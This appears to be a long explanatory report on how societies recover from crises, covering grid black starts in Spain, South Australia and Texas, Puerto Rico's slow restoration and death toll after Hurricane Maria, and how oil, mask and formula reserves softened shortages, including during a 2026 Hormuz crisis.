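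| 17:49 to 19:53 | Operators join most of the Spanish islands |
| 18:36 | Spain starts sending power to Portugal |
| 22:30 to 23:32 | About half of Spanish demand is back |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is fully restored |
| 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is fully restored |
| 07:00 | 99.95% of Spanish demand is back |

The Spanish report gives two times for the halfway point, 22:30 and 23:32. With either one, the average outage in Spain lasted roughly ten hours, if power returned at a fairly steady rate between the times in the table.

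Spain's restart plan divided the country into seven zones and relied on hydro plants to start most of them. By 15:30 eight islands were operating, according to Power Peak Digest. But several black starts failed. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the European inquiry, lists Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia among the places that had to wait for power from neighbouring zones. The Spanish report, however, mentions hydro islands in Galicia and Asturias–Cantabria, so presumably only some of the plants there failed.

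The three main islands all depended on foreign power. France supplied the ones in Catalonia and the Basque Country, and Morocco supplied 100 MW to the one in the south. The Moroccan supply cut out unexpectedly at 14:34, and the southern island had to start again. The Spanish government concluded that the foreign links were essential to the quick recovery, because they powered the equipment that large gas plants needed to start.

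Portugal's experience suggests that a restart can be much slower without early power from a neighbouring grid. According to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), Portugal began with black starts and got help from Spain only later. Its first successful black start came more than three and a half hours after the collapse, whereas Spain had French power within 11 minutes. Portugal still finished first, but it had a much smaller grid to restore and Spain was helping by the evening.

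Communication failures also caused delays. The grid operators' own phone systems kept working, but those of some distributors and power plants failed. Distributors could not operate some substations remotely, even after power had reached them, and had to send staff to work the switches by hand. Operators also had little information about small solar plants and could not control them, which made it harder to keep the islands stable.

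The day after the blackout, Spanish authorities were investigating five deaths that might be connected to it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Three members of one family may have inhaled carbon monoxide from a generator, a woman died after problems with an oxygen machine, and another person died in a fire started by a candle. Studies of death rates might give a different total. The weather was mild, and a similar outage during a heatwave or a freeze would probably have killed more people.

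### South Australia, 2016

On 28 September 2016, tornadoes knocked down transmission lines in South Australia. The voltage dipped repeatedly, several wind farms reduced their output, and the main link to the neighbouring state of Victoria overloaded and disconnected. About 850,000 customers lost power.

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the grid, was paying two gas-fired plants to be ready for a black start. Both had passed earlier tests, but according to AEMO's final report of March 2017, neither performed as planned. At Quarantine, near Adelaide, a small turbine started, but a switch tripped when staff tried to use the turbine to start a larger one. AEMO blamed the order in which staff had operated the switches. At Mintaro, the diesel generator meant to start the plant broke down.

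The failures probably caused little delay because Victoria's grid was still running and operators could bring in power over the link. The first customers had electricity again within three hours. After a little over four hours, operators had restored about 40% of the demand they could reach, and by midnight 80% to 90%. Some customers in the north and west waited much longer because the storm had destroyed the lines that served them. A black start can't help such customers until crews rebuild the lines, which took months in parts of Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria.

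South Australia's experience therefore suggests that a grid can recover even if its restart plants fail, as long as a healthy neighbouring grid can help. It is little evidence of how a grid without such a neighbour would fare.

### Texas, 2021

In February 2021 a severe freeze hit Texas, whose grid has only a few small links to its neighbours. Frozen equipment and fuel shortages caused about three-quarters of the failures at power plants, according to a joint inquiry published that November by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. Most of the fuel problems involved natural gas.

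American grids run at 60 Hz. Shortly before 2 a.m. on 15 February, the frequency in Texas fell below 59.4 Hz. Many generators there disconnect to protect themselves after nine minutes below that level. The frequency stayed that low for 4 minutes and 23 seconds, until operators cut off enough customers to bring it back up.

The grid would not necessarily have collapsed when that time ran out. The lowest reading was 59.302 Hz, and at 59.3 Hz automatic equipment would have started cutting off more customers, which might have saved the grid. But losing many more generators at once could have overwhelmed that equipment.

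A black start would have been very difficult. The inquiry found that most of the 28 generating units under contract to restart the grid had an outage, lost some of their output or failed to start at some point during the storm. These problems did not all happen at the same time, and nobody had to use the units to restart the grid, so it is unclear how many would have worked that night.

Having many restart units helps only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If each of two units has a 20% chance of failing and the failures are unrelated, both will fail 4% of the time. If both rely on the same pipeline, which could freeze, the chance that both fail may be close to 20%. In Texas, the cold that nearly collapsed the grid also disabled the plants that would have been needed to restart it.

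Officials from the Texas grid operator said afterwards that a total collapse could have left the state without power for months. That may be too pessimistic, since most of the transmission lines were intact. But plants were frozen, gas was short and hardly any power was available from outside, so the restart would probably have taken much longer than Spain's. Several days seems a reasonable minimum.

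Even without a collapse, millions of people lost power, some for days. The state health department counted 246 deaths from the storm, most from hypothermia. Some would have died even if the power had stayed on, but the figure gives some idea of how dangerous a much longer and wider outage could have been.

### Who pays for restart plants, and who tests them?

A power plant that can start without outside power earns nothing extra from electricity sales in a normal year. When it restarts a grid, everyone benefits, including those who paid nothing towards that ability. Governments and grid operators therefore have to require the ability or pay for it.

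Spain requires certain plants to provide restart service. The government's report recommends penalizing plants that fail to provide it and letting newer technologies take part. In Australia, AEMO buys the service under contract, and generators and electricity customers split the cost equally. Texas takes bids from plants, pays the winners an hourly standby fee, and recovers the money from electricity suppliers. Under any of these arrangements, a plant can collect its fee or meet its legal duty for years without anyone finding out whether it would work in an emergency.

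Tests reduce this problem but don't remove it. US rules require each restart unit to be tested at least every three years. The European inquiry recommends the same interval and, according to Digital Substation, also recommends new tests after significant changes to voltage controls or protective equipment. A typical test cuts a plant off from outside power and checks that it can start. Testing the later steps is harder, because operators would have to black out customers to practise reconnecting them. The inquiry therefore also recommends that grid operators, distributors and plants train together at least every three years.

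A successful test also doesn't guarantee that a plant will have fuel. Gas-fired restart plants may rely on pipelines and processing stations that need electricity. In Texas, some of the power cuts hit gas facilities, which further reduced the supply of gas to power plants. Storing fuel at the plant helps, but someone has to pay for the tanks and check that the equipment can still burn the fuel.

Backup power limits the time available for a restart. When the grid is down, substations use batteries to work their switches and send readings, and phone networks run on batteries or diesel generators. If these run out before grid power returns, operators can no longer monitor or control parts of the grid, which slows the restart. The European inquiry recommends that grid operators and important plants have at least 24 hours of communications that don't depend on public networks. That would have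 been enough for Spain in 2025, but not for a restart lasting several days.

### Why announcing a restart plan can't prevent a collapse

The European Central Bank calmed bond investors in 2012 with a promise, but a promise to restart a grid can't prevent its collapse, because a protective switch trips when the voltage is too high, however good the restart plan is. Grid operators can prevent some collapses by keeping spare capacity, controlling voltage or cutting off customers in time, as they did in Texas. Governments can also order plants to keep running. A black start begins only after those measures have failed, so it can reduce the harm only by shortening the outage.

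Shortening an outage can still prevent a great deal of harm, because each hour tends to do more damage than the one before. Hospitals run low on diesel, phone masts go dead, food spoils and water pumps stop. Suppose a blackout costs a country €100 million an hour for the first 12 hours and €300 million an hour after that. These numbers are invented, but they show why the length of the outage matters so much:

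| Length of outage | Total cost |
|---|---|
| 18 hours | €3 billion |
| 4 days | €26.4 billion |

The longer outage lasts a little over five times as long but costs almost nine times as much. In this example, a restart plan that prevents the longer outage is worth €23.4 billion, even though it did nothing to prevent the collapse.

The restarts in Spain and South Australia are poor evidence of how long an outage would last without power from a neighbouring grid. Both places had a working grid next door, which made up for the failure of some or all of their own restart plants. If the whole continental European grid collapsed at once, France would have no power to send, and Spain would have to rely much more on its hydro plants, several of which could not restart their own regions in 2025.

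## What did Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria show about failed restoration?

A black start can bring a grid back within a day or two only if most of its lines are still standing. Hurricane Maria, which crossed Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, destroyed so many lines that crews had to rebuild much of the grid, and the last customers waited about eleven months for power. Puerto Rico is an American territory, so it could call on a rich national government, a federal disaster agency and a long-established system for borrowing repair crews. All of them helped, but much of the help came late.

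### A bankrupt utility and two hurricanes

The Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority (PREPA), a public monopoly, served about 1.5 million customers. It owed about $9 billion, its costs exceeded its revenue, and in July 2017 a federal oversight board put it into a form of bankruptcy. *2017 Hurricane Season* (2019), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, describes years of poor maintenance. PREPA had stopped trimming the trees near its lines to save money, which made the storm damage worse.

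Hurricane Irma passed just north of the island on 6 September and cut power to about two-thirds of customers. Two weeks later, Maria cut power to every customer. Most of the grid was still down in mid-November, and until January PREPA could not estimate how many customers had power.

| Date | Weeks after Maria | Customers with power |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2018 | 15 | 58% |
| 10 February | 20 | 75% |
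| 7 March | 24 | 90% |
| 21 May | 35 | 99% |
| 15 August | 47 | 100% |

These percentages leave out buildings too badly damaged to receive power safely. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of households across the island, which had gone an average of 84 days without electricity by the end of 2017. In the most remote areas, 83% of households had been without power since the storm. PREPA's figures for 2018 add about 20 days, bringing the average wait to somewhat over three months.

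### Why help came slowly

American utilities normally handle big storms through mutual aid. A utility that has lost much of its grid asks for help through an industry association, and utilities elsewhere lend it lineworkers, trucks and equipment. The damaged utility pays their costs. The system is voluntary, and crews come only after the damaged utility has asked for them.

PREPA waited six weeks after Maria to request mutual aid. On 26 September it gave a repair contract worth up to $300 million to Whitefish Energy, a Montana company that had two full-time employees when the hurricane struck. PREPA's director said Whitefish had been willing to start without a large advance payment, which mattered because PREPA had hardly any cash. After an outcry, the governor called for the contract's cancellation on 29 October, and PREPA made the mutual aid request two days later.

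Two industry experts arrived on 3 November to assess the damage, and management teams followed in December. Lineworkers lent under the request first appear in GAO's weekly counts on 2 February, more than four months after the storm. By then, the total number of lineworkers had reached almost 6,000, up from about 1,800 in early November.

The federal government agreed on 26 September to pay the full cost of emergency work, so a shortage of money can't explain the whole delay. But PREPA had reason to worry about bills that would come due before the federal payments arrived. In its review of the hurricane season, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA, 2018) acknowledged similar doubts about whether Puerto Rico could repay states that sent help, though some states were willing to send it anyway.

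PREPA was overwhelmed, so FEMA put the Army Corps of Engineers in charge of federal grid repairs on 30 September. The Corps had never led such a job in a domestic disaster and had no contract ready for it. It awarded two contracts in mid-October, but a formal protest against one of them delayed its plans to bring in more workers. PREPA, its contractors, the Corps and a group of New York utilities were all repairing the same grid, and the governor did not appoint one person to oversee them until 22 November.

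The crews also lacked parts. Texas and Florida were buying poles, wire and transformers after their own hurricanes, and some items were available only as fast as factories could make them. PREPA had stored few spares on the island, and mainland utilities didn't use some of its types of equipment, so suppliers had to fill special orders.

Supplies had to come by sea or air. The port of San Juan reopened after three days, at first only in daylight, and a barge from the mainland took about a week. Debris blocked roads, and many truck drivers were dealing with damage to their own homes. With 95% of mobile phone towers out of service, officials couldn't easily find out where help was most urgently needed. A week after the storm, they still didn't know the condition of 37 of the island's 69 hospitals.

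FEMA kept emergency supplies in a warehouse in Puerto Rico, but it had sent out more than 80% of its stock of several important items after Hurricane Irma. Route Fifty's *FEMA Acknowledges Shortcomings In Puerto Rico Hurricane Response* (2018) reports that no cots or tarpaulins were left when Maria hit. Schwartz's *FEMA report acknowledges failures in Puerto Rico disaster response* says that FEMA had 695 generators in stock nationally but only 31 on the island three days after the storm. The Corps eventually installed more than 2,300, far above the previous record of 310 after Hurricane Katrina.

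Some of these problems were foreseeable. FEMA's plans assumed that a disaster would cut power to 73% of the island, and did not account for the grid's poor condition or the government's lack of cash. They also assumed that at least one of FEMA's two supply bases in the area, in Puerto Rico and the U.S. Virgin Islands, would survive a major hurricane, but the storms hit both. A 2011 exercise had suggested that Puerto Rico would need extensive federal help to move supplies.

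### How many people died?

By early December 2017 the government had counted 64 deaths. The island's forensic institute had to confirm each one, which meant taking the body to San Juan or sending an examiner to it. Doctors also had little training in certifying deaths after a disaster, according to George Washington University's *GW Report Delivers Recommendations Aimed at Preparing Puerto Rico for Hurricane Season* (2018). If someone with heart disease died after weeks without medicine, the certificate might list only the heart disease.

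Researchers avoid this problem by estimating excess deaths, the number of deaths beyond what they would expect in a normal period. They don't need to know why any particular person died. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest method, which compares the number of death certificates with the number from the year before.

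| Source | Period | Deaths | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official count | To early December 2017 | 64 | None |
| Cowan and colleagues, rise in death certificates | 13 September 2017 to 31 March 2018 | 1,650 | None |
| George Washington University, excess deaths | September 2017 to February 2018 | 2,975 | 2,658 to 3,290 |
| Kishore and colleagues, excess deaths | 20 September to 31 December 2017 | 4,645 | 793 to 8,498 |

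The rise in death certificates is lower than the number of excess deaths because many people left the island. Suppose 1,000 people die in a normal month. If a tenth of the population leaves and 1,000 still die, there are roughly 100 excess deaths even though the count hasn't changed. The George Washington team compared registered deaths with the number expected from past years, given the age and sex of the people who remained. It estimated that the population fell from 3.33 million in mid-September to 3.05 million in mid-February, according to the summary published by Latino Rebels.

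The result depends heavily on that estimate of how many people left. Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues (2018), in *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria*, reported that the same method gives only about 1,200 deaths with ordinary census figures. They preferred the higher number because the census figures missed much of the sudden departure after the storm. The published confidence interval doesn't include this source of uncertainty, so it is too narrow.

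Kishore and colleagues didn't use death certificates for the period after the storm. In early 2018 their interviewers visited 3,299 randomly chosen households and asked who had lived there in 2017 and who had died. Among 9,522 people there had been 18 deaths before the hurricane and 38 in the 102 days after it. They converted the second figure into a yearly rate:

38 / (9,522 − 18) × 365 / 102 ≈ 14.3 deaths per 1,000 people

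The official rate for the same months of 2016 was about 8.8, and applying the difference to the whole population gives 4,645 excess deaths. But each death in the sample represented about 320 on the island, so a handful more or fewer would have changed the result by well over a thousand. The researchers stressed the range, and Harvard FXB Center (2018) wrote in answers to questions about the study, "We do not know exactly how many people died." The survey also missed people who had lived alone and died, since nobody was left to answer. Correcting for this raises the estimate to 5,740.

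The George Washington figure lies well inside the survey's range, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The George Washington figure is more reliable because it used every registered death instead of a sample of 38 deaths. Axios' *Hurricane Maria's official death count raised to 2,975 after study* (2018) reported that the governor adopted 2,975 as the official toll. A review cited by Cowan and colleagues puts the total at 3,000 to 3,500, so about 3,000 is a reasonable figure to use. None of these estimates includes people who left and died elsewhere. University of Toronto's *New study shows higher death toll among Puerto Ricans following Hurricane Maria* reports 514 additional deaths among people of Puerto Rican origin in the United States over six months.

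### Deaths linked to lost power and care

In Kishore and colleagues' survey, families blamed about a third of the deaths after the storm on delayed or interrupted medical care, and nearly a tenth directly on the hurricane. About 14% of households could not get medicines, and almost 10% reported problems with breathing equipment that needed electricity. If delayed or interrupted care also caused a third of the 3,000 excess deaths, that would be about 1,000 people. This estimate is rough because it rests on about a dozen deaths in the survey and on relatives' judgement.

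The causes of death on the certificates fit this account. Cowan and colleagues found that the risk of dying from sepsis was 43% higher than the year before, from Alzheimer's disease 23% higher, from heart disease 18% higher and from diabetes 15% higher. Many people with these conditions depend on daily medicines, clean water or constant care. Deaths from cancer did not rise, but missing a few weeks of cancer treatment would rarely kill someone so soon.

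Remote areas waited much longer for electricity, yet Kishore and colleagues found no clear link between remoteness and the death rate. This is some evidence against the idea that slow restoration caused deaths, but their sample included so few deaths that they could easily have missed a link. Poverty seems to have mattered a great deal, since the George Washington study found that the risk of dying was 60% above normal in the poorest municipalities and stayed high after February. Nobody has established how many of the 3,000 who died would have lived if the power had come back sooner.

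### Florida and the Virgin Islands

Irma also struck Florida, on 10 September, and more than six million customers there lost power. Ten days later, only 75,000 of them, just over 1%, were still without it. Puerto Rico took almost eight months to get down to that share.

Florida's response was much better organized. The state had predicted in its plans that 31.3% of residents would lose power, and 31.8% did. It had also practised using its mutual aid agreements before the storm.

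But Florida also had a far easier job. Two-thirds of its residents never lost power, so crews were mostly repairing a working grid. Irma had weakened by the time it reached the mainland. Repair trucks could drive in from neighbouring states on highways that were open within days, and FEMA had one of its largest warehouses in nearby Atlanta. Florida's utilities had money and better-maintained lines. Maria was also the third major hurricane to hit the United States in four weeks, and by then 81% of the staff trained on FEMA's system for tracking supplies were already working in Texas or Florida.

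The U.S. Virgin Islands are a closer comparison. They too are remote islands with an insolvent utility, and the same two hurricanes damaged more than 90% of their overhead lines. They had restored power to 90% of customers by 25 December, ten weeks before Puerto Rico did. But their utility had only about 55,000 customers, so a few hundred workers could make a big difference. Puerto Rico's size and mountains must explain some of the ten-week gap, and the slow response probably explains the rest.

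The six-week delay in requesting mutual aid gives another rough limit on how much harm a better response could have prevented. If all the repairs had happened six weeks earlier, the average outage would have fallen from a little over 100 days to about 60. This is optimistic, because extra crews would still have been short of parts. If deaths from interrupted care had fallen in proportion, about 400 fewer people would have died. The response therefore probably made the disaster considerably worse, but most of the harm would have happened even if the response had been competent.

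Late help was still much better than none. Between early November and mid-May, PREPA's own employees made up only about 27% of the lineworkers, averaged over the weekly counts. Working alone, they would have needed roughly two years to do what took about six and a half months. By July 2018, FEMA had committed about $3.2 billion to restoring power, which PREPA, a bankrupt utility, could never have raised by itself. Without outside help, the blackout would have lasted longer than eleven months, so even a backstop that works badly can prevent more harm than its delays cause.

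### The grid in 2025 and 2026

Many of the repairs were temporary. Crews had attached some lines to damaged poles, according to GAO. Puerto Rico estimated in 2018 that modernizing its energy sector would cost $30 billion. Congress had provided billions for rebuilding, but HSToday reported that federal agencies had not funded any long-term grid projects by July 2019.

Private companies now run the system, with LUMA Energy operating the lines and Genera PR operating PREPA's old power plants. On 16 April 2025 the whole island lost power again. This time the lines were intact, and nearly everyone had electricity back within about two days, even though Puerto Rico has no neighbouring grid to restart from. This suggests that the 2017 blackout lasted so long because of physical destruction, much more than because of the collapse itself.

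Everyday service has kept getting worse. In the year to June 2026, network faults left the average customer without power for more than 28 hours, a record and 8% more than the year before, according to *Nuevo récord de apagones* (Guillama Capella, 2026). *Generation problems at EcoEléctrica and Aguirre* (Garcia Melazzo, 2026) reported that failures at two power plants that July cut off more than 310,000 customers.

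The island is also short of about 800 megawatts of dependable generation. To keep the grid running, the operator cut off some customers 15 times in July and August 2026, almost as often as in all of the previous summer (Santos, 2026, *Puerto Rico Had 15 Load Shedding Events in Two Months*). The government had planned to bring in temporary generators, but the federal oversight board demanded that it cancel the agreement. In August the governor had not said whether she would comply (Guillama Capella, 2026, *With no temporary power generation in sight*). For July to September, LUMA reported more frequent but shorter outages (Guillama Capella, 2026, *Más apagones, pero de corta duración*).

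## How much do reserves and emergency deliveries soften shortages?

A reserve of fuel, food or medical supplies can replace the usual source until it recovers, but only as fast as people can move the goods out and only while the stock lasts. FEMA's stock of tarpaulins in Puerto Rico had run out before Hurricane Maria arrived.

### Days of cover

The usual measure of a reserve is days of cover, the stock divided by daily use or daily imports. It can mislead because it leaves out how quickly the goods can leave storage. Suppose a reserve has usable stock S and maximum daily release R, and the daily shortfall is D. If D is no larger than R, the reserve covers the whole shortfall for S/D days. If D is larger, the reserve lasts S/R days, and supply is still short by D − R on each of those days.

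Suppose a country has 120 million usable barrels of oil and can release at most 2 million a day:

| Daily shortfall | Daily release | How long the reserve lasts | Still missing each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 120 days | 0 |
| 2 million | 2 million | 60 days | 0 |
| 5 million | 2 million | 60 days | 3 million |

In the last row, the country's stock replaces only two-fifths of the missing oil for 60 days, though dividing the stock by the shortfall would suggest 24 days of complete cover.

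### How oil reserves work

The US Strategic Petroleum Reserve stores crude oil in salt caverns in Texas and Louisiana. Congress created it in 1975, after Arab producers cut off oil exports to the United States. In an emergency, the government sells the oil or lends it to companies, which must later return it with extra barrels.

The United States also belongs to the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose 32 member countries must hold oil stocks equal to 90 days of net imports. Some governments own these stocks, while others require companies to hold them. Members can agree to release oil together and have done so six times since 1974.

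Releasing oil from reserves helps even countries that receive none of it. The energy researcher Jason Bordoff explains in *The Strategic Petroleum Reserve* that almost all oil now sells at prices linked to a few world benchmarks, so a disruption anywhere raises prices everywhere. Extra supply lowers them for the same reason.

### What the releases did to prices

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the US government sold 180 million barrels over about six months, and its IEA partners released another 60 million alongside. Two Treasury officials estimated the effect on American petrol prices (Harris and Wolfram (2022), in *The Price Impact of the Strategic Petroleum Reserve Release*). One of their methods is simple enough to reproduce:

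1. The releases added about 1.33 million barrels a day to a world market of roughly 100 million, or 1.33%.
2. When oil becomes 1% more expensive, people use somewhere between 0.08% and 0.2% less of it in the short run. To get buyers to use an extra 1.33%, the price therefore has to fall by between 6.7% (1.33/0.2) and 16.7% (1.33/0.08).
3. With oil at about $105 a barrel, that is a fall of $7 to $17.50. A barrel holds 42 gallons, so petrol becomes 17 to 42 cents a gallon cheaper.

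The calculation assumes that producers don't respond to the lower price and that refiners pass on the whole saving. Harris and Wolfram doubted that refiners would do so because refineries were already very busy. Visualizing Energy's *Can releases from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve lower energy prices?* reports that many other analysts expected a drop of only about 15 cents a gallon. Petrol briefly cost about $5 a gallon that June, so even the high estimate is less than a tenth of the price.

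Statistical evidence from earlier releases also points to modest effects. Kilian and Zhou (2020), in *Does Drawing Down the U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve Help Stabilize Oil Prices?*, used monthly data from 1977 to 2018 on world economic activity and on oil production, prices and stocks. Governments tend to release oil when the market is already in trouble, so they estimated how the reserve normally responds to the market. They treated changes in the reserve that this response didn't explain as independent policy decisions and calculated their effect on the price.

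| Release | Estimated effect on the price of a barrel |
|---|---|
| After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 | $2 lower after seven months |
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | $3 lower after three months |
| Libyan civil war, 2011 | $12 lower after four months |

The first two releases were small. The government sold about 17 million barrels in 1991, five months after the invasion, and 11 million after Katrina. The method can also miss part of the effect if traders expected the release, as they probably did in 2011.

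### The Hormuz crisis of 2026

War between Iran and the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 and soon closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about 20 million barrels of oil and fuel a day. On 11 March the IEA's members agreed to release 400 million barrels, the largest release ever. According to the IEA (2026), pledges later reached 426 million, including 172 million from the United States and 80 million from Japan.

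An analyst at the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie calculated that the IEA's release of 400 million barrels would cover about four weeks of the disruption (Crooks, in *Oil prices rise despite IEA reserves release*), which implies a shortfall of around 14 million barrels a day. But the United States planned to spread its share over 120 days. If every IEA member had kept the same pace, the total would have been 3.3 million barrels a day, enough to cover only about a quarter of the shortfall each day for four months.

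Brookings' *The timing of the impending crude crisis* (2026) makes a similar calculation for crude oil alone. From mid-April, the strait carried 13.5 million fewer barrels of crude a day than before the war. Pipelines that bypass the strait and a prewar surplus offset 6.4 million of that, leaving a shortfall of 7.1 million. Emergency stocks covered 2.5 million, about a third of the shortfall, and Brookings expected them to run out by July.

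The oil came out more slowly than planned, and over a longer period. By late August the US reserve had fallen by 126 million barrels, but the plan had been to release 172 million by about the end of July. IEA members had released about 330 million barrels by mid-October, an average of about 1.5 million a day (Schuler (2026), in *IEA Moves to Accelerate Oil Reserve Releases as Hormuz Crisis Drags On*).

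A Dallas Fed model allows a rough estimate of how much growth the release saved. *What the closure of the Strait of Hormuz means* (Kilian, Plante and Richter, 2026) estimates that losing 20% of the world's oil for a quarter cuts annualized global growth in that quarter by 2.9 percentage points, and that losing 10% cuts it by 1.6 points. Each additional 1% of world supply lost therefore cuts growth by about 0.13 points. At that rate, a release of 3.3 million barrels a day would have saved about 0.4 points, and the actual average of 1.5 million saved about 0.2. Without the release, the loss of growth would have been perhaps 7% to 25% larger, depending on the pace of the release and on how much oil got out by other routes.

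Delaying a shortage helps more if the disruption ends soon. In the same model, world growth over the whole of 2026 falls by 0.2 points if the strait reopens after one quarter and by 1.3 points if it stays closed for three. By September, oil flows through the strait had recovered to 10.9 million barrels a day, but the shortage had moved to diesel. The Middle East and Russia were exporting about 1.3 million fewer barrels a day of diesel and similar fuel than a year earlier. In October the IEA agreed to speed up the remaining releases, including just over 20 million barrels of diesel, enough to cover that gap for about 15 days. The American reserve holds only crude oil, so it helps little when refining is the bottleneck.

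The US strategic petroleum reserve held 270.5 million barrels on 27 November, its lowest level since 1982 and 38% of its capacity (Jeles (2026), in *US strategic petroleum reserve nears 1982 record low amid global oil-market pressures*). Some of that oil has to stay in the caverns for them to work properly. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *ENR Energy Affordability Monitor* cites experts who put the practical minimum between 250 and 300 million barrels. If the minimum is 250 million, the usable oil would last about two weeks at the release rate planned in March. But analysts expect the stock to fall to about 240 million, so the true minimum may be lower. IEA members together still had roughly 1.1 billion barrels of emergency stocks in October (Fitzgerald (2026), in *IEA members support faster release of reserve oil stocks*).

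### Masks and ventilators, 2020

When Covid-19 reached the United States, the federal Strategic National Stockpile held about 12 million usable N95 masks, the tight-fitting kind that protects health workers. Officials estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion a year, or 9.6 million a day. At that rate, the stockpile would last about 30 hours. It had distributed about 85 million of the masks during the 2009 flu pandemic, and the government had never fully replaced them.

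Buying more masks was difficult because every state and almost every country wanted them at once, and several governments restricted exports. 3M, the largest American producer, was making about 35 million N95 masks a month in the United States in March and did not reach 95 million a month until late in the year. If the official estimate was right, a reserve to cover the first six months would have needed about a billion masks.

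The ventilator shortage turned out to be less serious. The stockpile had roughly 16,600 machines ready for use, and about 2,000 others didn't work because a maintenance contract had lapsed. New York's governor alone asked for 30,000. The state received only a few thousand from the stockpile, but it never needed nearly as many as he requested, and California and Oregon lent out machines while their own hospitals were quieter. Unlike masks, which hospitals use up, a ventilator can move to another hospital when a patient no longer needs it, so a small stock can treat more patients if outbreaks peak at different times.

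By that autumn the stockpile held more than 100,000 ventilators, probably far too many. The government had bought them when the forecasts were at their worst, and most arrived after the first wave.

### The infant formula airlift, 2022

In February 2022 Abbott recalled some of its powdered infant formula and closed its factory in Sturgis, Michigan, where inspectors had found dangerous bacteria. The factory made about a fifth of the country's formula. Tariffs and strict labelling rules had kept most foreign brands out, so few imports were available to replace the lost supply, and the government had no reserve.

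Regulators relaxed the import rules in May, and the government began flying in formula from abroad. The first military flight landed on 22 May with enough formula for about half a million 8-ounce bottles. By 26 June the airlift had brought in enough for about 19 million bottles.

To compare this with national consumption, suppose that American babies together drank as much formula as 2 million babies fed on nothing else, at three and a half bottles a day each. That is a rough guess, but it gives an idea of the scale:

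| | Millions of bottles a week |
|---|---|
| National consumption | about 49 |
| Normal output of the Sturgis factory | about 10 |
| Airlift, average over its first five weeks | about 4 |

The airlift supplied about 8% of what the country needed in those weeks, an amount the factory could have made in two weeks. In the 13 weeks before the first flight, the closure had already reduced the factory's production by about 130 million bottles, though other factories made up some of this by producing more. Reopening the factory was also slow. It restarted on 4 June, flooded less than two weeks later, and didn't resume making Abbott's main brand until late August.

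The airlift was more useful to some families than these totals suggest. The first flight carried less than two hours of national formula consumption, but all of it was special formula for babies allergic to cow's milk protein. Officials said it would meet 15% of a week's national demand for such formula. When a shortage is worst for a small group with no substitute, a small delivery to that group can prevent much of the harm.

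### Do public reserves displace private ones?

Companies store oil partly because they hope to sell it at a high price in a shortage. If they expect the government to release its own oil and keep the price down, they have less reason to store it. Suppose companies would hold 100 million barrels without a public reserve, but only 70 million once the government holds 200 million. The reserve adds only 170 million barrels to the country's stocks, although taxpayers paid for 200 million. In the extreme case, which Brian Wright and Jeffrey Williams analysed in 1982, private stocks shrink by as much as public stocks grow, so the reserve adds no protection.

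Kilian and Zhou found that companies offset part of a release in the short run by adding to their own stocks, but that this made little difference to the study's estimates. Commercial stocks in the United States also rose by 17 million barrels between late March and mid-July 2022, during the large release. Companies therefore seem to offset some of a release, but far from all of it. Without a public reserve, they would probably store too little, because they ignore the harm that a shortage does to everyone else and may fear that the government will cap prices just when their stocks become valuable. Governments can instead require companies to hold stocks, and such stocks made up 119 million barrels of the pledges in 2026.

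### Political releases

Petrol prices matter to voters, so governments may be tempted to use a reserve when there is no emergency. On 18 October, three weeks before the midterm elections, the White House's *President Biden to Announce New Actions to Strengthen U.S. Energy Security* (2022) presented a sale of 15 million barrels as a way to lower costs. The sale was the last part of a release announced in March, and Russia's war was a real threat to supply, even though the timing looks political.

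Congress has done more obvious damage to the reserve through budget and spending laws that required or approved oil sales. The government sold about 140 million barrels under these laws between 2017 and 2023, according to Energy Factbook's *U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2026). At the release rate planned in March 2026, that oil would have lasted another 100 days.

Requiring agreement among IEA members makes it harder to release oil for political reasons, but it can also delay justified releases. Libya's civil war disrupted supply in February 2011, but the joint release didn't come until June. Refilling the reserve has few political rewards. Filling all the empty space at August 2026 prices would have cost about $36 billion, and Congress has provided about $170 million for oil purchases since 2025. Companies must return the oil they borrowed in 2026, but Kilian and Zhou found that such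 loans eventually raise prices, presumably because the borrowers must buy oil to repay them.

### Why a promise of goods is weaker than a promise of money

People hoard goods for much the same reason that depositors run on a bank. Suppose 1,000 families each use one tin of formula a week, deliveries stop for two weeks, and a reserve holds 2,000 tins. The reserve is exactly enough if everyone buys as usual, but 2,000 tins short if every family also wants two spare tins at home. Families who expect this have good reason to shop early. A central bank facing a similar rush for its own currency can create as much as people want, so nobody gains by being first.

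A promise to release goods can discourage hoarding if the stock is large compared with the likely shortage. Bordoff thinks hints of a release helped limit oil prices in 2012, when sanctions on Iran were reducing its exports. The threatened loss was small, and the US reserve was nearly full. In March 2026, by contrast, oil rose from about $85 to $99 a barrel in the week the IEA announced its record release. The price might have risen further without the release, but traders could work out that the oil would cover only part of the shortage.

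Promising a fixed price can make a reserve run out sooner. If a government sells oil at $80 and everyone knows the price will jump to $120 when its stock is gone, speculators will buy all the remaining oil just before the jump. The economist Stephen Salant showed that such attacks can empty a reserve long before ordinary buyers would have. The United States avoids this by selling its oil at market prices, but then it can't guarantee buyers a particular price. Shops can also make a small stock last longer by limiting how much each customer buys, as several large American chains did with infant formula in 2022.

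## What legal powers do rescues rest on, and do they survive the crisis?

A government with enough money, fuel or masks still needs legal authority to hand them out. American rescues have relied mainly on five powers, which Congress created for very different purposes.

| Power | What it allows | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act (1932) | Emergency loans outside the Fed's normal rules, including loans to companies that aren't banks | At least five Fed governors and the Treasury secretary |
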